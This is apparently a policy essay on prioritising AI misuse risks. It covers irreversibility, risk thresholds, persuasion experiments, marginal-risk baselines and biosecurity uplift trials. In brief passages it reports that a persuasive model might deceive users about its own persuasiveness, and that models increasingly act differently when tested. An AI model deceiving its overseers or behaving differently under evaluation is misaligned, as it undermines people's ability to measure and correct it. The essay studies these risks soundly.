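Suppose that the smallest attack counted kills 10 people, and that the chance of an attack killing more than x times as many is x to the power of −1.1. This is a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy-tailed losses. Attacks then kill 110 people on average. Only one attack in 1,000 kills more than about 5,300 people, but those attacks account for 53% of expected deaths.

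Suppose an analyst has records of 100 attacks. There is a 90% chance that they include none of the rare giant attacks, in which case the recorded average will typically be less than half the true one. In the other 10% of cases, the records include at least one giant attack, and the average is likely to be far too high. These errors cancel out across all possible sets of records, but any one analyst's average is probably too low.

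Like the argument about hospitals, this argument corrects an estimate. An analyst who has already allowed for very large incidents missing from the record has no reason to raise the category's priority again. The argument also assumes that losses from AI misuse are heavy-tailed, which nobody can check yet because there have been too few large incidents. Losses from investment fraud probably have a less extreme distribution than those from pandemics, since a victim can lose only what they own, while infections can multiply.

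### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the classic argument about irreversibility in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop wild land when its value as wilderness is uncertain. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting leaves both choices open. If waiting will bring better information, it has a value, which economists call *option value*, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

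Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is also irreversible. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company can no longer make the model unavailable once anyone can download the weights.

Suppose that a company's publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for two years, but there is a 20% chance that the model turns out to be dangerous and its misuse does 45 units of harm a year. The expected gain is 10 − 0.2 × 45 = 1 unit a year, so publishing now is worth 2 units over the two years. If the company instead spent the first year testing and published in the second only if the model proved safe, the expected gain would be zero in the first year and 0.8 × 10 =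 8 units in the second. Waiting is worth four times as much as publishing now, even to someone who does not mind taking risks.

Waiting has this value only if it brings information. If the company learned nothing from the tests, it would be in the same position a year later and would have lost a year's gain.

The same reasoning distinguishes the two categories in the opening example. Investigators can learn from separate deaths how the misuse works, and if they find a measure after two years that halves the toll, the ten-year total falls from 10,000 to 6,000. The massacre offers no earlier deaths to study, so its expected toll over the decade stays at 10,000. The two tolls are equal only if nobody learns from the deaths. This is a reason to guard against the massacre in advance, although it also means that work on the separate deaths may produce results sooner.

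Controls can also cause irreversible harm. Patients may die because restrictions delayed a drug, and scientists who leave a field may not return when the government lifts the restrictions. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours whichever choice is easier to undo. A short delay before publishing a model's weights is usually easier to undo than publishing them, but a permanent ban on a line of research may not be easier to undo than allowing it.

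### Harm that is too fast for a response

Any response takes time, because somebody has to notice the harm, decide what to do and act. Harm that occurs in the meantime can only be prevented beforehand. If an outbreak doubles every three days and health officials need 12 days to confirm it and act, 1,000 infections become 16,000 before their first measure takes effect. A bank that discovers a new kind of scam after 12 days will have lost money, but it can still protect most of its customers.

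Speed therefore affects when to act more than how much to spend. Governments can deal with slow harm once evidence has accumulated, but safeguards against fast harm have to be ready before the first attack. These safeguards cost money even if no attack comes. OpenAI introduced new monitoring as its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead at about 20%.

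Whether harm spreads too fast to contain also depends on the available defences. Raman and colleagues suggest dealing first with the risks that have the fewest feasible defences. Physical protection against CBRN attack is often slower and more expensive than a software patch, so they would set a firm limit earlier for those weapons than for cyberattacks. This is a sensible general rule, but an attack on unpatched software can spread within minutes, and an organisation may take weeks to install an existing patch.

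### Limits set in advance

If some harms are too fast or too permanent to correct afterwards, companies need to decide in advance which risks they will not accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. In February 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations for setting these thresholds.

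They want thresholds set well short of the point where disaster becomes likely. For example, a model whose weights a company plans to publish might have to stay below half the ability of a human expert on dangerous tasks. Some thresholds should apply to what a model can do without its built-in refusals, because users can trick a model into answering or retrain it to stop refusing. They also follow earlier work by Koessler and colleagues in wanting stricter thresholds for harms that appear sooner.

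Uncertainty counts against the developer in this scheme. Suppose the threshold is a 15-point increase in novices' success at a dangerous task, and a study finds an increase of 10 points with a confidence interval from 2 to 18. The average is below the threshold, but the interval includes it. Raman and colleagues would require a larger study before anyone concluded that the risk was acceptable. They would respond to a small increase with closer investigation, because treating every detectable increase as intolerable would punish developers for running sensitive tests.

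Unlike most company frameworks, the list by Raman and colleagues also covers harms that are already widely documented. It has eight categories, including discrimination, economic disruption and "toxicity", which covers child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A model crosses the threshold for CBRN weapons if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as the internet and technical manuals. It crosses the threshold for illegal sexual material simply by complying with a request to produce it. Raman and colleagues first drafted their proposals around malicious use of advanced capabilities, then widened them after workshops and comments from other experts, partly to include damage that builds up gradually.

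The proposed thresholds are imprecise. A sample threshold for misinformation refers to an increase in reach of "x%" without specifying the number. Raman and colleagues do not think companies should set these numbers alone, and they cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. They also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, although regulators may weigh benefits against risks below that level.

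### Can worst-case reasoning justify anything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made that objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He was criticizing the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments should restrict an activity that might cause grave harm even if nobody can show the harm is likely. But the restriction might cause grave harm too. If an AI model refuses to answer questions about viruses, a vaccine could arrive later, and if it refuses to look for software flaws, a hospital's network could stay vulnerable. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both acting and not acting. Sunstein thinks it appears to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and ignore others.

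He also warns that people neglect the probability of a disaster when it is vivid enough. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a billion deaths has the same expected harm as 1,000 certain deaths a year. Adding a zero to an imagined death toll is much easier than proving that a probability is ten times smaller than someone claims. Giving extra weight to scale, speed and irreversibility would make the problem worse, because the imagined disaster would score high on all three.

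Defenders of precaution can reply that they don't have to accept every imagined disaster, because they can require evidence for its probability as well as its death toll. They can also examine the worst outcome of a control as carefully as the worst outcome of misuse. Sunstein himself accepts narrower forms of precaution against catastrophic and irreversible risks when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, provided that governments also account for the costs and new risks that the precautions create.

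That reply works only if people apply it, and the company frameworks do so only in part, since they require a plausible route to disaster but set no minimum probability. Uncertainty about probability can easily outweigh any adjustment for scale. If experts put the yearly chance of the massacre anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, its expected toll is between 100 and 10,000 deaths. Doubling its weight because hospitals would be overwhelmed matters little compared with that hundredfold range. Scale, speed and irreversibility are better used to choose between categories with similar expected harm, and to decide which safeguards must exist before the first attack, than to multiply estimates of harm.

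### The people being harmed now

Another objection, which Raman and colleagues cite from Khlaaf and colleagues, is that a narrow focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities takes effort away from today's hazards. Testing teams, regulators and legislators have limited time, so work on a hypothetical virus leaves them less time to help people already harmed by tools that make fake nude pictures.

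Another argument concerns fairness. The 1,000 people who die each year may come mostly from the same groups, just as scammers often take older people's savings and classmates target girls with fake pictures. A pandemic would put nearly everyone at risk. A society that repeatedly lets the same people be harmed by misuse, because they are harmed one at a time, treats them worse than the total harm indicates. Their deaths are also certain, while the massacre may never happen.

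People who prioritize catastrophic risks answer that the victims would be just as real, even though nobody can identify them yet. If the estimates are right, ignoring the 1% risk loses as many lives on average as ignoring the separate deaths. They can also argue that the two problems often need different resources. Police, banks and social media companies do much of the work against fraud and abusive images, while an AI company's biology tests need virologists, who could do little to fight fraud.

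This second answer is only partly true, because the two problems can compete for public money, legislative time, political attention and the work of an AI company's safety team. Where they do, I see no argument from scale, speed or irreversibility that cancels a present victim's claim.

They also give a government reasons to prepare for a catastrophe, but the size of each budget still depends on how much people trust the 1% figure.

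### Persuasion as a hard case

Mass persuasion by AI could reach millions of people, but it works gradually and its effects may be reversible. Whether it deserves priority depends heavily on whether people who have been persuaded can change their minds back.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 divided experts. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher at another organisation found the decision reasonable because he considered persuasion hard to test before release and more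 ambiguous than help with a weapon.

The EU's final code of practice, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation among its four specified risks, and Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its framework that September. Harmful manipulation is also one of four categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. But OpenAI sets no risk levels for manipulation there, describes its approach as "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The company's main framework still left out persuasion in September 2026, according to the list of risk categories in a Russian news report, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026).

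#### Would people want to undo it?

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that persuasion may be irreversible after all. It accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with once they have started. But people have to want to undo a harm, and successful persuasion could remove that wish. A sufficiently persuasive model might also convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not especially persuasive, in which case nobody would try to repair the damage even if they could in theory.

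The reasoning is valid if persuasion is strong enough and lasts long enough. OpenAI's earlier framework reserved its critical rating for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and a society exposed to such a model might well be unable to correct itself. The post argues that the problem would begin well below that level but gives no measurements, while a study published in June 2026 provides some.

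#### What the experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

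| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved over the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policy proposals, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI models and see what a model would have written at any point in their old conversations, but AI still led them by 4.1 points.

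AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

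In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

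#### Fading beliefs and permanent decisions

These results count against the claim that today's AI persuasion is irreversible. About 85% of the effect on attitudes disappeared without any organised attempt to undo it. The follow-up was not originally planned, and only some participants returned, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found AI's remaining advantage after accounting for dropouts.

But the experiments tested only a few conversations per person, and many people talk to chatbots every day. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. They also paid participants to spend several minutes in a written discussion, which a political campaign would struggle to arrange for millions of voters. A message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness.

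A belief can also fade after it has done permanent damage. Someone who changes their mind in November cannot take back a vote they cast in October, and a minister cannot undo the deaths of soldiers in a war promoted with the help of an AI model. Persuasion is most dangerous when it leads to a decision with a deadline and lasting consequences. OpenAI's criterion could cover such cases because it concerns whether the eventual harm is irremediable and does not require the change of belief to last.

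The study also weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release, because the researchers compared several leading models with human experts using a method that a company could repeat on an unreleased model. The method measures a capability and cannot show how likely anyone is to swing an election with it, but capability tests in biology have the same limitation. The evidence gives companies good reason to test for persuasion before release and to repeat the tests as models improve. It gives much weaker support for restrictions as strict as those on biological weapons, because the effects measured so far mostly wear off and campaigners, teachers and charities also need to persuade people.

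## Substitutability: what attackers could do without the AI system

Suppose that an AI model has two dangerous capabilities, A and B, and that attackers cause 1,000 units of expected harm a year with each. If the model lacked A, attackers would turn to other tools and still cause 950 units. If it lacked B, they would cause only 200. A ranking by total harm ranks A and B equally, even though the model adds 50 units of harm through A and 800 through B.

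Those differences are the *marginal risk* of each capability:

marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system available − expected harm with the best means available without it

The amount subtracted depends on the *baseline*, the set of tools and knowledge that attackers would otherwise have. Capability A has high *substitutability*, because attackers can easily reach the same outcome by other means. Records of harm cannot show substitutability. A police database would list all 1,000 units under A as AI-related, although 950 would have happened anyway.

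Small errors in the baseline can lead to large errors in estimated marginal risk. If attackers without capability A would cause 800 units of harm rather than 950, the baseline drops by about 16%, but A's marginal risk quadruples from 50 to 200.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Capability B raises expected harm fivefold. A capability that raised it tenfold, from 1 unit to 10, would add only 9 units. Researchers usually report the results of AI misuse experiments as ratios, which can't be used directly to rank risks.

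### Substitutes for a novice and for a state

An attacker's alternatives may include search engines, textbooks, human experts, older software and other AI models. What counts as a substitute depends on the attacker. A state weapons programme employs virologists, so a chatbot that answers questions about viruses adds little to it. A lone attacker with no expert to ask could gain much more. Fifteen years ago, a skilled Photoshop user could already make a convincing fake nude picture, but most fourteen-year-olds didn't have that skill.

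The number of people in each group matters too. Suppose that 10 expert groups each have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack, with or without AI, and that AI raises the chance for each of 10,000 novices from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of attacks by experts is 1 either way, while the expected number by novices rises from 0.1 to 1, so all the marginal risk comes from the people least likely to succeed individually. This is why so many tests recruit novices, but these tests may miss an important group between novices and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

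Another AI model is a full substitute only if three conditions hold, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London. Attackers must know that the other model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable, since attackers may simply use the best-known chatbot and may find a downloadable model hard to run. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths.

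### The 2024 framework

The idea entered AI policy through an argument about whether companies should publish their models' weights. Researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor first wrote a policy brief that urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned this advice into six steps:

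- Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
- Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
- Describe the defences that already exist.
- Present evidence of the risk that open models add.
- Assess how easily people could defend against that addition.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies, on subjects including phishing, biological weapons and child sexual abuse material, against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to demonstrate an added risk, but they did not conclude that the six were wrong.

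They also worked through two cases. For automated searches for software flaws, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low because attackers had used automated search tools for years, there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws.

The researchers found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images. Older tools had already done plenty of harm. One of them, a bot on the messaging service Telegram, made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But people can adapt an open model to produce pictures of a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted model, others need hardly any skill to use it. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. The researchers thought it more feasible to act against the distribution of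 adapted models and of the pictures themselves.

This reverses the order in the companies' frameworks, which put cyberattacks near the top and leave out sexual imagery. The result helps the case for putting observed harm first, because it shows that a harm can be both often recorded and hard to produce without AI.

The comparison's "low" rating for cyber, from February 2024, is no longer a safe guide, though. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, Claude has carried out most of an espionage campaign, and OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Both models are closed, so neither case establishes what open models add.

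Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover threats nobody has thought of.

The concept soon spread beyond open models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm that attacks such as phishing and ransomware would cause without AI, then calculates how much AI adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing every open release with existing tools and closed models, but notes that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day is not enough, because users may later retrain an open model and weaken its safeguards.

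### Fixed and moving baselines

A baseline can stay fixed at a past date or move as new tools appear. In its framework, OpenAI suggests using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a risk is "net new". According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, which did not yet take safeguards into account.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Suppose attackers with 2021 tools would cause 200 units of harm a year, each new model adds 9 units, and a company releases any model that adds no more than 10.

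| Release | Expected harm after release | Increase over 2021 | Increase over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 209 | 9 | 9 |
| 2nd | 218 | 18 | 9 |
| 5th | 245 | 45 | 9 |
| 10th | 290 | 90 | 9 |

The company stops at the second release if it uses the fixed baseline, but approves all ten if it uses the moving one. With the moving baseline, expected harm rises by 90 units although no single model breaks the rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

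*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let the total risk rise undetected. The total rises faster when there are many developers. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total goes up by about 10%. Taking smaller steps would not help, because a company could pass every test by releasing models more often. The post tentatively suggests limiting how fast risk may rise over time.

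#### When every company can blame another

A moving baseline that includes competitors' models can also hide harm that those models enable together. Suppose two companies offer capability B from the opening example. If either withdrew its model, attackers would use the other and still cause 1,000 units of harm. Each company could therefore truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, even though harm would fall by 800 units if both withdrew.

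Meta's 2025 framework gave a model the top rating only if an attack "would not occur without this particular model". If two models were equally helpful, neither could meet this test, because an attacker could use the other. Meta's 2026 wording, "substantially contribute", largely avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

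By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind could relax security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable. OpenAI set more conditions. To lower its safeguards, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

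Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough to use such clauses. A company would have to measure a competitor's capabilities and learn about safeguards the competitor may keep secret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution.

OpenAI's promise to keep higher standards than a less careful developer would slow a decline in standards, but might not prevent one. If every company keeps its standards only slightly above those of the least careful, they will all lower their standards when that company does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that taking competitors' expected future models into account could lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind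 down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model. Raman and colleagues object most strongly to comparing each open-weight release with the previous one, which they call a "slippery slope". Nobody can recall weights once they are published.

European transport regulators use a moving baseline without this problem. One of their principles requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Because a new railway usually replaces an old one, the total risk should hold steady or fall. A new AI model generally adds to the models already available, so it can increase the total risk even if it is slightly safer than its predecessor.

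#### The case for letting the baseline move

A fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. In 2026, refusing to give help that was unavailable in 2021 may protect nobody if a free model already gives the same help. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers while others use weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

A fixed baseline measures how much AI has added to a danger since a given date, while a moving baseline measures how much one more release would add now. The fixed baseline is more informative for ranking categories of misuse, because a category should not lose priority just because several companies already sell the dangerous capability. When deciding on one model's safeguards, a company also needs to know what attackers can get elsewhere. Publishing both figures would be sensible, since a small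 increase over last month's models means something different when the increase over 2021 is large.

### Information that is already public

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model. The exclusion can therefore cover a chatbot's answer if the same information is in a public library, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

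The exclusion is partly common sense. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a chatbot may give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so does Wikipedia. Making the chatbot refuse would inconvenience students and doctors without stopping anyone who can use a search engine. Early experiments supported this view. In a 2024 exercise by Mouton and colleagues, teams playing attackers planned biological attacks. Kapoor and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet. They add that a lack of information may not be what stops most attackers.

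Even when the facts are public, finding, selecting and explaining them is arguably a form of help. Pupils learn more with a tutor, even though anyone can buy the books the tutor teaches from. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies said the chatbots had given detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had been "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A search engine cannot easily do that, because users have to know what to look for.

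Relman's account is alarming, but it does not measure how much the AI system would help an attacker. He is an expert who could recognise a good answer, and there was no comparison group.

A better test gives everyone internet access but gives only some people AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology. ("In silico" means on a computer, and LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

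The comparison group could search the web freely, so access to the facts online was no substitute for a model that could find and apply them. The experiment had weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the test questions posted online. Ten of the 57 alternated between working with and without AI, while the rest did only one. But the gap is wide enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

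How much the exclusion in SB 53 covers therefore depends on whether people compare a chatbot's single sentences or its whole answers with public sources. Nearly every sentence a chatbot writes about biology contains only public information, but no public source explains why one person's experiment failed that afternoon. The narrower reading of the exclusion, which compares whole answers, fits the evidence better because it exempts general facts without exempting tailored help.

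### How researchers measure uplift

*Uplift* is the measured improvement in a person's performance when they use an AI system. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. The table draws on the studies by Zhang and Hong, and on a comparison of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

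| Study | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024: 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2024: 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025: 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025: test of Claude Opus 4 | Plans to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the performance |
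| Zhang and colleagues, 2026: 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026: 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference |

AI has begun to make a large difference to written work, but no study has yet found a clear effect on completed laboratory work. Very small studies, such as Anthropic's laboratory test with eight people, could easily miss an effect, so this finding depends heavily on the largest trial.

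#### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

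The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 1.6%, or raised it to about 17%. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

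Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is good evidence against a huge effect, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the rate without AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

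Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of its chatbots fell between the second and eighth weeks. Participants who used AI more intensively were not more successful at growing cells. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

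#### Were the models or the novices at fault?

Better models might change little if the novices were held back by a lack of manual skill, but uplift could grow quickly if the problem was bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. It found that only 29 people had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had credited 56 people with choosing the right materials, including many who had ordered several and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of those 56 finished, practical skill had seemed to be the obstacle.

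This suggests that bad advice was a larger part of the problem than it first appeared. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, but better answers to the old questions do not show that these models would help a new group of novices produce anything.

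Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial using 2026 models, so the best available evidence on hands-on work concerns models more than a year old. Hong and colleagues note that both the models and people's skill in using them are changing.

Hindustan Times reports that on a written test of practical virology, experts scored 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices would have done better if they had copied the model's answers more faithfully. The comparison with experts is less striking than it looks, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

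### What the tests leave out

Researchers cannot legally or ethically test whether novices can make smallpox, so they have to use harmless stand-ins, and the results may not apply to the real pathogen. Hong and colleagues used a virus that laboratories routinely use to deliver genes, supplied the equipment and materials, simplified the DNA work and tested each task separately. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain a dangerous organism, or turn a virus into a weapon and release it.

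These gaps could bias the results in either direction. An attacker would face more obstacles than the participants did, and AI might help with only some of them. The models in the trial ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so they may have been more helpful than a public chatbot. Participants in the internet group could read online forums but could not post questions or ask a friend, so they had less help without AI than many real attackers would. An attacker might also work at night, keep going for years and care far more about succeeding than someone paid by the hour.

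Even the comparison with "the internet" is becoming artificial, because search engines now show AI-written summaries. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to turn them off. Future trials will compare AI with a version of the web that fewer and fewer people use.

Secrecy also leaves gaps in the evidence. Some biology test questions are confidential because publishing them could inform attackers or let developers train models on the answers. An advisory board that included national security experts assessed the risks of publishing Hong's trial and authorised publication. These precautions are reasonable, but they make it harder for outsiders to check or repeat the most relevant work. Classification has a similar effect for nuclear weapons, so marginal risk is often hardest to measure for the weapons that could do the most damage.

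A trial could underestimate how much a model would help an attacker if the model behaves differently when tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

### Sceptics of biological risk

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, doubts that instructions are enough to unleash a deadly agent. According to Hindustan Times, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and do it differently next time. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider the current safeguards sufficient.

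The sceptics' main argument concerns *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people gain from experience and find hard to write down. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops would-be attackers, a chatbot that supplies written knowledge adds little risk, however well it scores on tests. The laboratory trial fits this argument, although the 2026 re-examination weakens it.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, replies that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. The three write for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological attacks. Learning to diagnose a failure that no handbook describes may take years, but they estimate that a novice without a supervisor can learn basic manual techniques in weeks. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. About 131,500 people earned biology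 or biomedical degrees in the United States in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international genetic engineering competition every year.

This reply makes an attack seem more likely, but it is less clear what it implies about the risk AI adds. If so many people can already do the work, an attacker could learn it or recruit someone without AI, which raises the baseline risk. A sceptic might add that hundreds of thousands of trained biologists have carried out very few attacks, which suggests that a lack of intent has limited attacks more than a lack of skill.

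On the other hand, AI contributes more when the remaining obstacles are low. Suppose an attacker needs both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out, and AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 10% to 50%. If the attacker has a 1% chance of having the skill, the overall chance of success rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but if that chance is 40%, it rises by 16 points. Jia and colleagues and the sceptics could therefore agree about what AI models can do, yet their estimates of the danger the models add could differ by a factor of 40.

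## What a control would achieve and what it would cost

Withdrawing an AI system entirely would remove its marginal risk. Most controls achieve less, because some attackers get past them and others switch to something else. Nearly every control also hinders honest users. The most serious risk may therefore be the wrong one to control first if the available measures would barely reduce it.

### From harm prevented to net gain

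Suppose that a control prevents 800 units of harm a year, but 40% of the attackers it blocks switch to something half as harmful. If all the blocked attackers would have caused equal harm, those who switch would have caused 320 units and now cause 160. The net gain is:

800 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 800) = 640 units

The control's net benefit is that figure minus the benefit that legitimate users lose. If they lose 700 units, the control does more harm than good.

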